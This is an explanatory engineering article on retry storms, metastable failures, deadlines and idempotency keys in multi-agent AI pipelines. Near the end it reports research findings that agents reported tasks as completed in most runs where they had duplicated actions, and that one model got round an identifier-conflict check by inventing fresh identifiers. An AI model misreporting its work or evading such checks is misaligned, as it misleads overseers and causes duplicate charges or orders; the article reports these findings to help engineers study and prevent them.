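# Cascading failures and retry storms in multi-agent AI pipelines

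## What cascading failures, retry storms and metastable failures are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a search engine, reading the result and choosing its next step. An agent pipeline connects several agents, the models they run on and their tools, so that some agents' outputs become other agents' inputs. Such a pipeline is a distributed system, a set of programs on different machines that depend on one another over a network. It can fail in ways that engineers of large web services have known about for decades. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail in turn.

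Consider, as an example, a pipeline that compares suppliers' prices every week. An orchestrator, the agent or program that splits up the task and combines the results, assigns one supplier to each of four research agents. All four look up documents through the same search tool. A fifth agent ranks the prices they return, and a sixth writes a recommendation. Each model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary code that carries out the model's tool calls, applies limits and returns results or errors.

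Suppose the search tool slows down, so that an answer takes twelve seconds instead of one. The harnesses time out after ten seconds and resend the request. The tool is still working on the abandoned requests, so it now does the work twice for each answer and slows down further. Other pipelines that share the tool start to time out and resend as well. One call (a request that needs an answer) has led to two attempts (each sending of that request) and two executions (the work the server does for each attempt). The amplification factor, the number of attempts that reach a component divided by the number of calls the task needed, is therefore two. A retry storm occurs when resent calls cause or prolong an overload.

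Now suppose that the search tool works, but one research agent misreads a price per hundred units as a price per unit. The ranking agent puts that supplier last, and the writing agent advises against it. Every component answers quickly and reports success, so a dashboard of response times and error rates looks normal. This is error propagation, the spread of a wrong result through agents that accept it and build on it. Researchers study it by planting errors and following them from agent to agent.

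A failure that begins as overload can also spread as bad output. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* notes that a server short of a resource may substitute lower-quality results. An agent that receives thin search results may then write a confident answer from them.

### The standard devices

Service engineers use several techniques to stop load from spreading. A timeout is the longest time a client waits for a request to complete. Without one, slow requests hold memory and connections until the server runs out, according to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. A retry sends the same request again, which works well against brief or random failures. The same article calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

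Backpressure is a signal from a busy component that makes its callers slow down. Load shedding means refusing or dropping some work so that the rest can finish. In Google's example, a server immediately returns an error whenever more than a set number of requests are in progress. A circuit breaker is a switch between a caller and a failing component. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the switch opens after a set number of failures within an interval, which stops the calls. It later lets some calls through as a test and closes again after enough of them succeed in a row.

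None of these devices does anything about the misread price, which arrives on time and without an error.

### Why some failures outlast their cause

Repairing a fault usually ends an outage, but some outages continue after the repair. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for these. A metastable failure is a degraded state that persists after its trigger has gone, because the system's own behaviour sustains it. The trigger is the event that pushed the system into that state, such as a surge in traffic or a faulty update. The sustaining effect is the feedback that keeps it there.

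The framework has three states. In the stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system also handles its load, but a strong enough trigger can put it into the metastable failure state. There it stays overloaded and has very low goodput, which is the rate of work completed in time to be useful. Users cannot distinguish the stable and vulnerable states in normal operation because the system serves every request in both.

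Bronson and colleagues use the example of a database that can serve 300 queries a second, with clients that retry a failed query once. Suppose 280 queries arrive each second, clients give up after one second, and the database works through its queue in order of arrival. Normally it has 20 queries a second to spare and no client needs to retry. Then a fault stalls it for ten seconds. The clients keep sending new queries, and after the first second they also resend the ones that timed out, so by the end of the stall about 5,300 attempts are waiting. The database needs almost 18 seconds to work through them. Any query that joins the queue now will expire long before its turn, and its client will send it again. The database therefore receives 560 attempts a second, completes 300, and falls behind by another 260 every second.

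By this point the trigger is gone. The database runs at full capacity, and its clients have no more queries than they had an hour earlier. But nearly all of its work is for clients that have stopped waiting, so goodput is close to zero. Marc Brooker calls this "Up, but down" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. Further repairs to the original fault would not help, because the long queue causes retries that keep it long.

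The database recovers from the same stall if fewer than 150 queries arrive each second. At 140, even if clients retry every query, they send 280 attempts a second, so the backlog shrinks by 20 a second. After about two minutes the wait drops below one second, queries succeed on their first attempt and the retries stop.

| Queries a second | Attempts a second if clients retry every query | State | Once a long backlog exists |
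|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 280 | Stable | It shrinks by 20 a second |
| 200 | 400 | Vulnerable | It grows by 100 a second |
| 280 | 560 | Vulnerable | It grows by 260 a second |

This is also why recovery is harder than it looks. Cutting traffic from 280 queries a second to 200 does not end the failure, even though the database can normally handle 200 easily. Operators have to bring the load below 150, stop the retries, or empty the queue, often by restarting.

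*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general formula for the boundary. A system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below C / (w_L × w_C), where C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. For the database, this limit is 300 / (2 × 1) = 150. If clients can retry twice, the limit falls to 100, and if they can retry indefinitely, there is no stable region.

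Above the limit, a system becomes more vulnerable as its load rises. Huang and colleagues proved that it still recovers if the amplification that builds up during the trigger stays below the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. That ratio is 1.5 at 200 queries a second but about 1.07 at 280, which leaves almost no room for amplification.

They also tested how sharp the boundary is, using a MongoDB database copied across three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for an answer, and retried up to four times. When the researchers cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, attempts peaked at about 20,000 a second, goodput fell by about 90%, and the system did not recover for the rest of the 500-second run. It did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, when the cut was 78%, or when the load was about 30% lower. The exact thresholds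 apply only to that setup, but they show that a system that recovers from one disruption may not recover from a slightly worse one.

Retries are only one possible sustaining effect. Huang and colleagues describe a database, again with a capacity of 300 requests a second, behind a cache that answers 90% of requests from stored copies. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, requests time out, and the application never gets the answers it needs to refill the cache. Operators choose to run in the vulnerable state because the cache lets the same database support ten times as many requests. Similarly, Brooker points out that adding more retries lowers the error rate a team sees from day to day but makes a small outage more likely to turn into a retry storm.

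Bronson and colleagues gave a single description of failures that engineers already knew by many names, including "death spiral" and "persistent congestion". Brooker thinks their paper overstates how new the phenomenon was, since control engineering and operations research had long dealt with similar problems. They left open how to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen yet.

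### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 and added one they studied from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. By their count, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade.

Retries sustained 11 of the 21 publicly reported failures, far more than any other mechanism. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug, were a trigger in about 45% of the failures, and surges in load were a trigger in about 35%. Many failures had more than one trigger. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

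Operators shed load in over 55% of the cases, by throttling or dropping requests. They also restarted servers to clear queues, added capacity, or changed a policy, for example by switching off a feature. Many first repaired the trigger, which does not end a metastable failure. Because they did not clearly understand the feedback, they also had trouble judging how much load to remove, which prolonged some outages. After one retry-driven incident, Spotify engineers added detailed logging for failed requests. In a later incident, this logging added work to every retry and worsened the overload.

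These percentages need caution because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, and several of the reports did not clearly describe a sustaining effect, so the researchers had to use their judgment. They also searched for signs such as growing retries and heavy load shedding, which probably raises the share of both in the sample. The study is good evidence that retry-driven metastable failures happen at many kinds of organisation, but it cannot be used to estimate their share of all outages. Retries are still a problem. When GitHub's engineers were restoring the coding assistant Copilot in August 2026, a client-side retry loop added to the traffic, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

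### Overload, passing cascades and metastable failures

An ordinary overload ends when its cause ends. In the MongoDB run with the nine-second cut in processing power, for example, requests failed and clients retried, but the system caught up once the cut ended.

A cascade can also end when its original cause does. If the search tool in the price pipeline is down for two minutes, the research agents fail, and the ranking and writing agents fail because they have no input. When the tool returns, the next run succeeds. Google uses "cascading failure" more narrowly, for a failure that grows over time through positive feedback. The broader meaning is more useful for agent pipelines, because many of the problems that spread through them, including wrong results, do damage without feedback.

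One outage in October 2025 included both a passing cascade and a metastable failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a defect that removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS management console until the database became reachable again. But the system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's virtual machines kept failing after the database came back at 2:25 AM. It had lost its leases on those servers, the records that let it control them, and had so many to renew that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 AM engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 AM the system had renewed all its leases.

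*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the literature, by treating metastable failure as a kind of overload, describes its symptoms and leaves out the cause. In their account, each component reacts to a shock in a way that would stabilize it in isolation but destabilizes another component. In a retry storm, the client resends requests that went unanswered, and the server works through everything in its queue. Each behaviour is reasonable, but together they keep the failure going. A remedy therefore need not reduce demand, and the researchers argue that a server can escape the storm by handling first attempts before retries. They also report a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers constantly oscillated, without the usual high latency and low goodput.

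Wrong results fit this scheme less neatly. Correcting the misread figure does not correct a recommendation the price pipeline has already sent out. The error persists in that document, but nothing renews it. If the agents kept notes in a shared file, and each run copied the wrong price from the file and wrote it back, the error would have a sustaining effect even without overload.

The calculations above all depend on clients following a fixed rule. Engineers can work out the limit of 150 queries a second in advance because the client is programmed to retry once. An agent that receives a timeout may resend the query, reword it, try a different tool or hand the problem to another agent, and its harness may already have retried before any error reached the model. It is unclear how much of what engineers know about overload still holds when callers choose their own next step.

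## Map the pipeline and calculate how retries multiply

Teams that run agent pipelines rarely have all their retry rules written down in one place. The client library has one retry limit, the agent framework has another, and the model also repeats some work on its own as it runs. The first step is to draw the pipeline and mark every place where work can repeat. Simple arithmetic then gives the load that a failure can create.

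### Draw the graph

A pipeline map traces one user request, with a node for each agent, model and tool and an arrow from each caller to whatever it calls. Each arrow's label shows how many calls one request normally makes and how many of them run at the same time. Nodes with several incoming arrows show where one agent's retries can make another agent fail. Agents that seem separate often share a model provider, a search tool or an account with a single quota. The map should also include other pipelines that use the same tool, because they take up the same capacity.

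Engineers cannot map the whole pipeline from the code alone. *NALAR* (Agarwal, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming pipeline in which a planning agent splits a request into subtasks, developer agents write the code, and a testing agent sends failed code back. The number of subtasks depends on the plan and the number of repeats depends on the tests, so the full graph exists only once the request has run. The paper's system records each call between agents, and what the call depends on, as the program runs. Engineers can get similar information from logs of real requests, using ordinary requests to find typical numbers of subtasks and repeats and the longest requests to make a first estimate of the maximum.

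In this version of the price-comparison example, buyers use the pipeline on demand, ten times a minute. Each of the four research agents sends five searches in parallel, so the pipeline makes 20 searches per request, or 200 a minute. The search tool can handle 400 a minute, so on a normal day it runs at half capacity.

### List every layer that can repeat a call

Pydantic's *Retries*, part of its agent framework's documentation, distinguishes five meanings of "retry" in an agent. A whole pipeline has at least six layers to check.

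| Layer | What it repeats | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | One network request | A retry setting, often left at its default |
| Gateway (a server that forwards calls to models or tools) | One network request, perhaps to a different provider | The gateway's configuration |
| Harness | One model call or tool call | A framework setting, or a loop in the team's own code |
| Model | A search, perhaps reworded | Only the session's limit on turns or tool calls |
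| Orchestrator | A research agent's whole task, including searches that worked | The orchestrator's turn limit, or a cap on delegation |
| User or scheduled job | The whole request | Often nothing |

Client libraries usually retry failed calls by default. Anthropic's Python client makes up to three attempts when it meets connection errors, rate limits or server errors, according to Anthropic's *Python SDK*. It also retries requests that time out, and its default timeout is ten minutes, so a single model call can hold up an agent for half an hour before the harness receives an error. OpenAI's Python client also makes up to three attempts, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, and AWS's Python client has the same default. Google's client for its Gen AI models makes up to five, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.

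Frameworks can add another layer of retries. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, allows six attempts per model call by default. If the client library underneath allows three, and both layers retry the same error, one model call can become 18 attempts. The agent platform Connic switches off the provider's own retries for this reason (*Runtime controls*). The calculation also depends on whether a setting counts retries or attempts, since two retries mean three attempts.

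Searching the code for known retry functions will miss some layers, so it is more reliable to make the tool fail during one test request and count the attempts that reach it. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) used pattern matching on 200 popular Python projects and found retry code in 23. They then searched 30 of the remaining projects in full and found it in ten, mostly as hand-written loops. Of the 73 production settings that stated a number of retries, 32 allowed more than five, and none of the 23 projects coordinated retries between services.

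Agent frameworks also limit how long a session can run, but they count different things. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the program running the agent calls the model, carries out any tool calls or hands over to another agent, and repeats. It raises an error once the session exceeds a maximum number of turns, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. LangGraph counts steps, and a round of parallel tool calls is one step however many calls it contains. A developer, nirgi, asked about this in the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* after a run made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching its limit of 50.

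In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran their LangGraph agents with the default limit at the time, 25 steps. Under that limit, a research agent in the price pipeline that alternates between the model and five parallel searches could make about 60 searches before the framework stopped it, although the plan allows for five. Defaults change between versions, so the map should show the installed version's limit.

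### Calculate how many attempts a failure creates

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, whatever happened to the others, and the caller makes up to n attempts. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability p, and the third only if both fail, which has probability p². The expected number of attempts per call is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

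When p is 1, every attempt fails and the sum is simply n.

Suppose three layers retry the same search, each with up to three attempts. The client library sends the request three times before it reports an error to the harness. The harness runs the tool call three times before it reports an error to the model, and the model tries the search three times before it gives up. The search tool receives attempts until one succeeds or 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 have failed, just as it would with a single layer where n = 27.

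| Share of attempts that fail | One layer (n = 3) | Two layers (n = 9) | Three layers (n = 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 6.13 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The top row shows why teams can run nested retries for months without noticing them. When one attempt in ten fails, three layers of retries produce almost exactly the same load as one, but in a full outage they produce nine times as much.

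For the price pipeline, a full search outage raises the load from 200 attempts a minute to 200 × 27 = 5,400, or 13.5 times the tool's capacity. Longer waits between attempts delay this load but do not reduce it if the outage outlasts the waits and new requests keep coming. If the orchestrator also delegates every failed task a second time, the load doubles to 10,800. More layers of retries multiply the load further. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, five layers with three tries each multiply the load on a database by 243.

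Mehan and Saluja use a similar formula but get higher numbers for partial failures, because they assume that every service in a chain has failures of its own. With three services, a 50% failure rate at each and three retries, their upper bound is 6.6. With the same settings, three layers of retries above one failing tool produce only 2.0. Their formula suits an outage that hits several components at once.

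### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats p as fixed, but overload raises it. Suppose the search tool's capacity falls to 150 a minute, it immediately refuses everything above that, and each refused search comes back a minute later. In the first minute, 50 of the 200 searches fail, or 25%. At that rate, the formula gives about 267 attempts a minute. But the 50 failed searches arrive on top of 200 new ones, so 100 fail in the second minute and 150 in the third, when the load reaches 300. The load levels off only after searches begin to use up their 27 attempts, at about 3,000 a minute, with 95% of attempts failing. The tool still answers 150 searches a minute, the same number as it would without retries.

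The formula can also greatly overestimate load. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services with up to three retries at each. In the worst scenario, 60% of requests failed at three of the services. Their upper bound on load was 10.3 times normal, but the simulated load peaked at 1.34 times normal because full queues dropped requests, backoff spread the retries out, and the run ended before the load had fully built up. Retries still lowered the share of requests that succeeded from 55% to 42%. These figures come from one simulated chain at half capacity, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere, but they do show that retries can be harmful even when the measured amplification factor is low.

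Parallel calls cause a different error, because they make the upper layers retry more often than the lower ones. If 5% of searches still fail after all their retries, an agent with five searches has a 23% chance of at least one failure. If the orchestrator delegates the whole task again whenever this happens, it repeats all five searches, including those that worked, so a 5% failure rate increases the number of searches by 23%.

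The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful for agents. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) examines published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on a benchmark of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts, which stay in the model's context and mislead it. The evidence for this is thin, because Yang calculated the success rate of later attempts from the same 81.2% it is meant to explain. Two other agents, which started afresh each time, also fell far short of the rate expected from independent attempts, and Yang puts that down to some tasks being harder than others.

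For calculating load, how the failure rate changes between attempts matters more than why it changes. If the first attempt fails with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, the expected number of attempts is 1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ + …. With Yang's estimates (24% for the first attempt and 89% after that), a task allowed up to three attempts uses 1.45 on average, compared with 1.30 if the failure rate had stayed at 24%.

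Iannillo and colleagues classified failure reports from public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. They found that 91% of the reported failures were permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone fixes the cause. The share in daily operation is probably lower, because people are more likely to report persistent problems. For permanent failures, p is 1, so an agent that keeps resending the same call will use up all its attempts. If the agent switches to a different tool instead, the extra load moves to another part of the graph, which needs its own calculation.

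### Work out when the pipeline can recover

Since p is so hard to predict during an overload, it is safer to assume the worst, which is that every call uses all its attempts. The pipeline will still recover once the original fault is gone if

call rate × maximum attempts per call < capacity

This is Huang and colleagues' boundary for a stable system when overload does not reduce capacity. Below it, any backlog shrinks because the tool can complete more attempts than the callers can send.

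The price pipeline fails this test because its maximum load is 5,400 and its capacity is 400. Removing two of the three retry layers lowers the maximum to 600, which is still too high. Even two attempts per search would bring it to exactly 400, with no margin. The pipeline could safely take six requests a minute with three attempts per search, but not even one with 27. The team can add capacity, accept fewer requests or lower the maximum, for example with a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of first attempts.

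The capacity in the inequality is what the tool can handle during recovery, which may be much less than usual. Google gives the example of a service that handles 10,000 requests a second but starts to crash at 11,000. If only 10% of its servers are healthy enough to work, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can stabilise. The call rate can also rise during a failure, because users resubmit requests and agents run extra searches when the first results are poor.

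The condition is also stricter than necessary for some tools. A search tool that rejected all excess attempts using almost no capacity would still answer 400 searches a minute, twice what the pipeline needs, so the backlog would clear despite the 27 attempts. The condition protects against the worse case, in which the tool accepts every attempt and spends its time on searches that nobody is waiting for any more.

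### Find cycles without a bound

These calculations assume that a maximum exists, but a cycle in the graph can remove it. Suppose the ranking agent can send a suspicious price back to a research agent for checking, which creates a cycle. Each research session has a turn limit, but the count restarts on every visit, and nothing limits the number of visits.

You can find such cycles by following the arrows from each node and marking every path that leads back to it. If the model's output, a tool's result or an error decides whether a cycle repeats, the cycle may have no reliable end. It needs a counter or time limit that stops it regardless of what the model produces, and the counter must not reset until the request finishes. Google recommends avoiding cycles between services altogether. It advises that a server receiving a request meant for another server should tell the caller where to send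 it instead of forwarding it. In the price pipeline, the ranking agent could return doubtful prices to the orchestrator, whose harness would count the checks.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for what they call "infinite agentic loops" in source code without running the program. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common form and builds a graph of model calls, tool calls, handovers and stored state. It then finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another, keeps those that repeat costly work or make the stored state grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. A language model filters out unlikely cases, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest.

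The graph analysis of 6,549 Python projects produced 340 candidates. The filter reduced these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% |
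| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 10.3% |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 7.4% |

Unlimited retries were the largest group, and many looked harmless in the code. In the LiteRAG project, the planner discards parsing errors and repeats the same request until the model returns a plan the program can parse. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop for empty answers. It adds a request for "a real output" to the prompt and calls the model again, so the prompt grows with each retry.

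Two-thirds of the confirmed cases were in projects built with LangGraph or AutoGen, where developers can create a cycle by connecting agents, without writing a loop. A search for loop statements alone will miss these cycles. Asking a general coding agent to look for them helps, but not enough. With three minutes per project, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases and raised 140 alerts in total.

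The 47 projects are under 1% of the sample, but this is not a good estimate of how common the problem is. It may be too low, because the researchers found seven more cases that IAL-Scan had missed, and they looked for those only in the 264 projects where it had already found candidates. The figure may also overstate the problem in practice, because the researchers confirmed by reading code that loops could run without a limit, but did not show how often they do.

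Hou and colleagues recommend turn or step limits on every agent run, caps and timeouts on every retry or repair path, and a maximum size for the message history. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, advises developers who reach the step limit unexpectedly to check for a cycle, and shows those with complex graphs how to raise the limit to 1,000. If the graph contains a cycle, raising the limit to get rid of the error only lets it run longer.

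## Set deadlines and make repeated actions safe

A cap on attempts limits how much work a failure can create, but not how long that work can take. Retries also become riskier once agents do more than search, because resending a payment that timed out may charge someone twice, while resending a search only uses capacity.

### Choose the time limits

A pipeline needs three kinds of time limit, because each one misses something.

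| Limit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt timeout | One attempt from start to finish | Several attempts in a row |
| Idle timeout | The gap between two pieces of a response | A response that keeps arriving but never ends |
| Task deadline | The whole task, with all retries and waits | A stalled attempt, until the time has run out |

gRPC's *Deadlines*, from the documentation of a common system for calls between programs, defines a deadline as the point in time at which a client stops waiting. gRPC sets none by default, so a client can wait forever.

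Engineers usually base an attempt timeout on how long calls normally take, but agent steps vary too much in length for this to work well. *Timely Machine* (2026) expresses an agent's total time as the sum of its generation time and tool time over all steps, and the number of steps depends on what the agent finds. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that the length of each step depends on model size, hardware, other requests in the same batch, tools and the network. One research agent might finish in 20 seconds while another takes four minutes.

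The most demanding requests fail on every attempt if the timeout is too short, but a small fault can use up all of a service's capacity if it is too long. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second that take 0.1 seconds each, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of the requests start to hang. With a deadline of 100 seconds, those requests alone would need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, so the service can handle only about 20% of its traffic.

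An idle timeout avoids part of this dilemma for model calls, because most model servers can send an answer piece by piece. A limit of 30 seconds between pieces detects a dead connection quickly without cutting off a long answer.

### Pass on the time left

Timeouts that teams set separately for each component often conflict. Suppose the orchestrator in the price pipeline waits 120 seconds for a research agent, whose harness allows three 60-second attempts at a model call. If the model server stalls, the third attempt starts at 120 seconds, just as the orchestrator gives up, so its result will go unused. If the orchestrator immediately delegates the task again, the old and new agents both send work to the stalled server for the next minute.

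Deadline propagation prevents this by having each caller pass on the time left. In Google's example, a server with a 30-second deadline works for 7 seconds and gives the next server 23 seconds. That server works for 4 seconds and gives the third server 19 seconds. gRPC sends the remaining time instead of the deadline itself because the clocks on two machines may differ.

With deadline propagation, the research agent receives a 120-second limit and must choose a number of attempts that fits. If its harness reserves 10 seconds for returning the answer, it can allow 60 seconds for the first attempt and 50 for the second, with no third attempt. Splitting the 110 seconds evenly between three attempts would be worse if a normal model call takes 40 seconds, because every attempt would time out after about 37 seconds, even on a healthy server.

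The components also have to stop their work when the deadline passes. A gRPC server cancels the call automatically, but the application must stop any other work it has started. For an agent, the harness must cancel its tool calls, subagents and model calls, which may otherwise keep using the model server.

Now suppose a buyer will wait 15 minutes for a recommendation. The budget could look like this:

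| Stage | Time allowed | Deadline after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator plans the task | 1 minute | 1:00 |
| Four research agents work in parallel | 7 minutes | 8:00 |
| Ranking agent compares the prices | 2 minutes | 10:00 |
| Writing agent drafts the recommendation | 3 minutes | 13:00 |
| Reserve | 2 minutes | 15:00 |

Each research agent has 420 seconds. Two model calls, each with up to two 75-second attempts, take at most 300 seconds. A round of parallel searches, each with up to three 10-second attempts, takes at most 30 seconds. That leaves 90 seconds for waits between attempts and for another search. With the default settings of Anthropic's client, a single stalled model call could take 30 minutes, twice the budget for the whole pipeline.

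Deadlines also let later stages use time that earlier ones save. If research ends at 5:00, the ranking agent has five minutes instead of two. If one research agent has not answered by 8:00, the orchestrator can continue with three prices, as long as the recommendation mentions the missing supplier. When the ranking agent sends a price back for checking, the check uses the reserve, so the time left also limits that cycle.

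The model does not perceive elapsed time, so the harness has to supply it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. They often did substantially better when told the remaining time at every turn than when told only the total at the start. The experiment assumed a fixed speed of 150 words a minute and had no tools, so it is weak evidence of how well agents would budget their time on a research task. Including the time left in each prompt still takes little effort, but the harness also needs to enforce the deadline.

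### Use progress signals and checkpoints for long tasks

A client with a timeout long enough for a 30-minute job takes 30 minutes to detect a dead server. Progress signals allow a shorter timeout. Under the July 2026 MCP specification, a client may restart its timeout clock whenever a tool reports progress, but should always enforce a maximum total wait. Otherwise, a tool stuck in a loop could keep the client waiting indefinitely by continuing to report progress.

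Another option is to end the call before the job finishes. With the extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server can answer a tool call with a job identifier, which the client uses to poll for the result. Model Context Protocol advises clients to store these identifiers durably, so that a client that crashes can return to the same job instead of starting a second one. This works only if the client received the identifier.

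A checkpoint is a saved record of finished work. If a research agent saves each price as it finds it, the next attempt only has to find the rest. Google makes an exception to its deadline rule for servers that write regular checkpoints during resource-intensive jobs. It says these servers should check the deadline after writing a checkpoint, so that they do not lose the work.

### A timeout leaves the outcome unknown

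A timeout means only that the client stopped waiting. The client sees the same error whether the request was lost, the server acted but its reply was lost, or the request is still in a queue. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, therefore never treats a timeout, a missing response or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. A general server error can be just as ambiguous, but a rate-limit refusal means the server has not acted.

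Some actions are safe to repeat without protection. Overwriting a file with the same contents gives the same result however often it happens, so engineers call it idempotent. Adding a line to a file, sending an email and charging a card are not idempotent. If the price pipeline also ordered from the recommended supplier and emailed the buyer, both actions would need protection against being repeated.

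In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how agents handle this uncertainty. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and compared 25,930 agent runs with a record of what the services had done. When the action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, six leading models almost always checked before resending and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74% because the agent saw no error.

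These figures may be optimistic, because each task told the agent to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the share of runs with a duplicate that a check could have prevented rose from 12% to 22%. The agents' reports were also unreliable, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Check before repeating

The obvious precaution is to check the outside system before trying again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested this in August 2026 in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their wrapper sits between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous error, it checks whether the action has taken effect. If the action has not, the wrapper resends it with an idempotency key. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.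 The researchers ran 25 simulated episodes for each combination of task, method and fault level, 300 in total, all with a Gemini Flash-Lite model.

| Fault level | Customer task: runs with duplicates | Invoice task: runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% without the wrapper, 0% with it | 32% without, 0% with |
| Medium | 44% without, 16% with | 52% without, 16% with |
| High | 72% without, 20% with | 76% without, 20% with |

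The wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% at the high fault level. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, versus 72% with the full wrapper and 58% without the wrapper. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking.

The comparison makes the wrapper look more effective than it is, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The fall in duplicates was statistically significant in only four of the six settings, and the researchers wrote the checks by hand for two simple tasks. When Li gave a similar wrapper to four newer models that were free to check for themselves, the wrapper changed the share of runs without errors or duplicates by at most three percentage points.

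An agent also can't always determine by checking whether a request is lost, whatever model it uses. Suppose an order times out and the agent finds nothing in the supplier's order list. Either the request is lost, or it is in a queue and will run in ten minutes. Every check made before then gives the same result in both cases. An agent that reliably completes lost orders must resend at some point, and if the original runs after that, the supplier receives two orders. Li proved that no policy based on checking alone can both reliably complete lost orders and avoid duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress.

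Waiting before checking prevents most duplicates when the delay has a known limit. When delayed requests always ran after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour avoided them in only 84% of runs. The average run then took about 50 simulated minutes, which is too long for the price pipeline's 15-minute budget.

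A check that cannot show recent actions can be worse than no check. In Li's tests, agents duplicated about 30% of the non-idempotent actions they could look up, but 13% of those they could not. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator.

### Give each action one key

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and perform its action only once. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The server stores the result with the key and returns that result if the key arrives again. Under the rules that Li copied from the payment company Stripe, the server also rejects a repeated key if the request details have changed.

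Idempotency keys work even when the original request is still in progress. When Li let every non-idempotent action accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates of in-progress requests fell from 61% to 9%, and the share with duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without a reminder.

Many tools do not accept keys, and others make them optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version. The paper's formal model shows that without a key, a repeated request can repeat both the payment and the order. Keys also expire. The tool layer in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so they would not protect a job restarted two days later.

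#### How agents defeat a key

To retry, a conventional program resends the request it saved, but an agent may write a new one. In 432 cases in Li's tests, agents retried a delayed request with its original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

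Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found the same weakness in agents that write code. They continued 17 failed runs with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and required it to give each action an identifier. This did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new identifiers. When the harness reported a conflict with an existing identifier, the model generated a new one to avoid the conflict.

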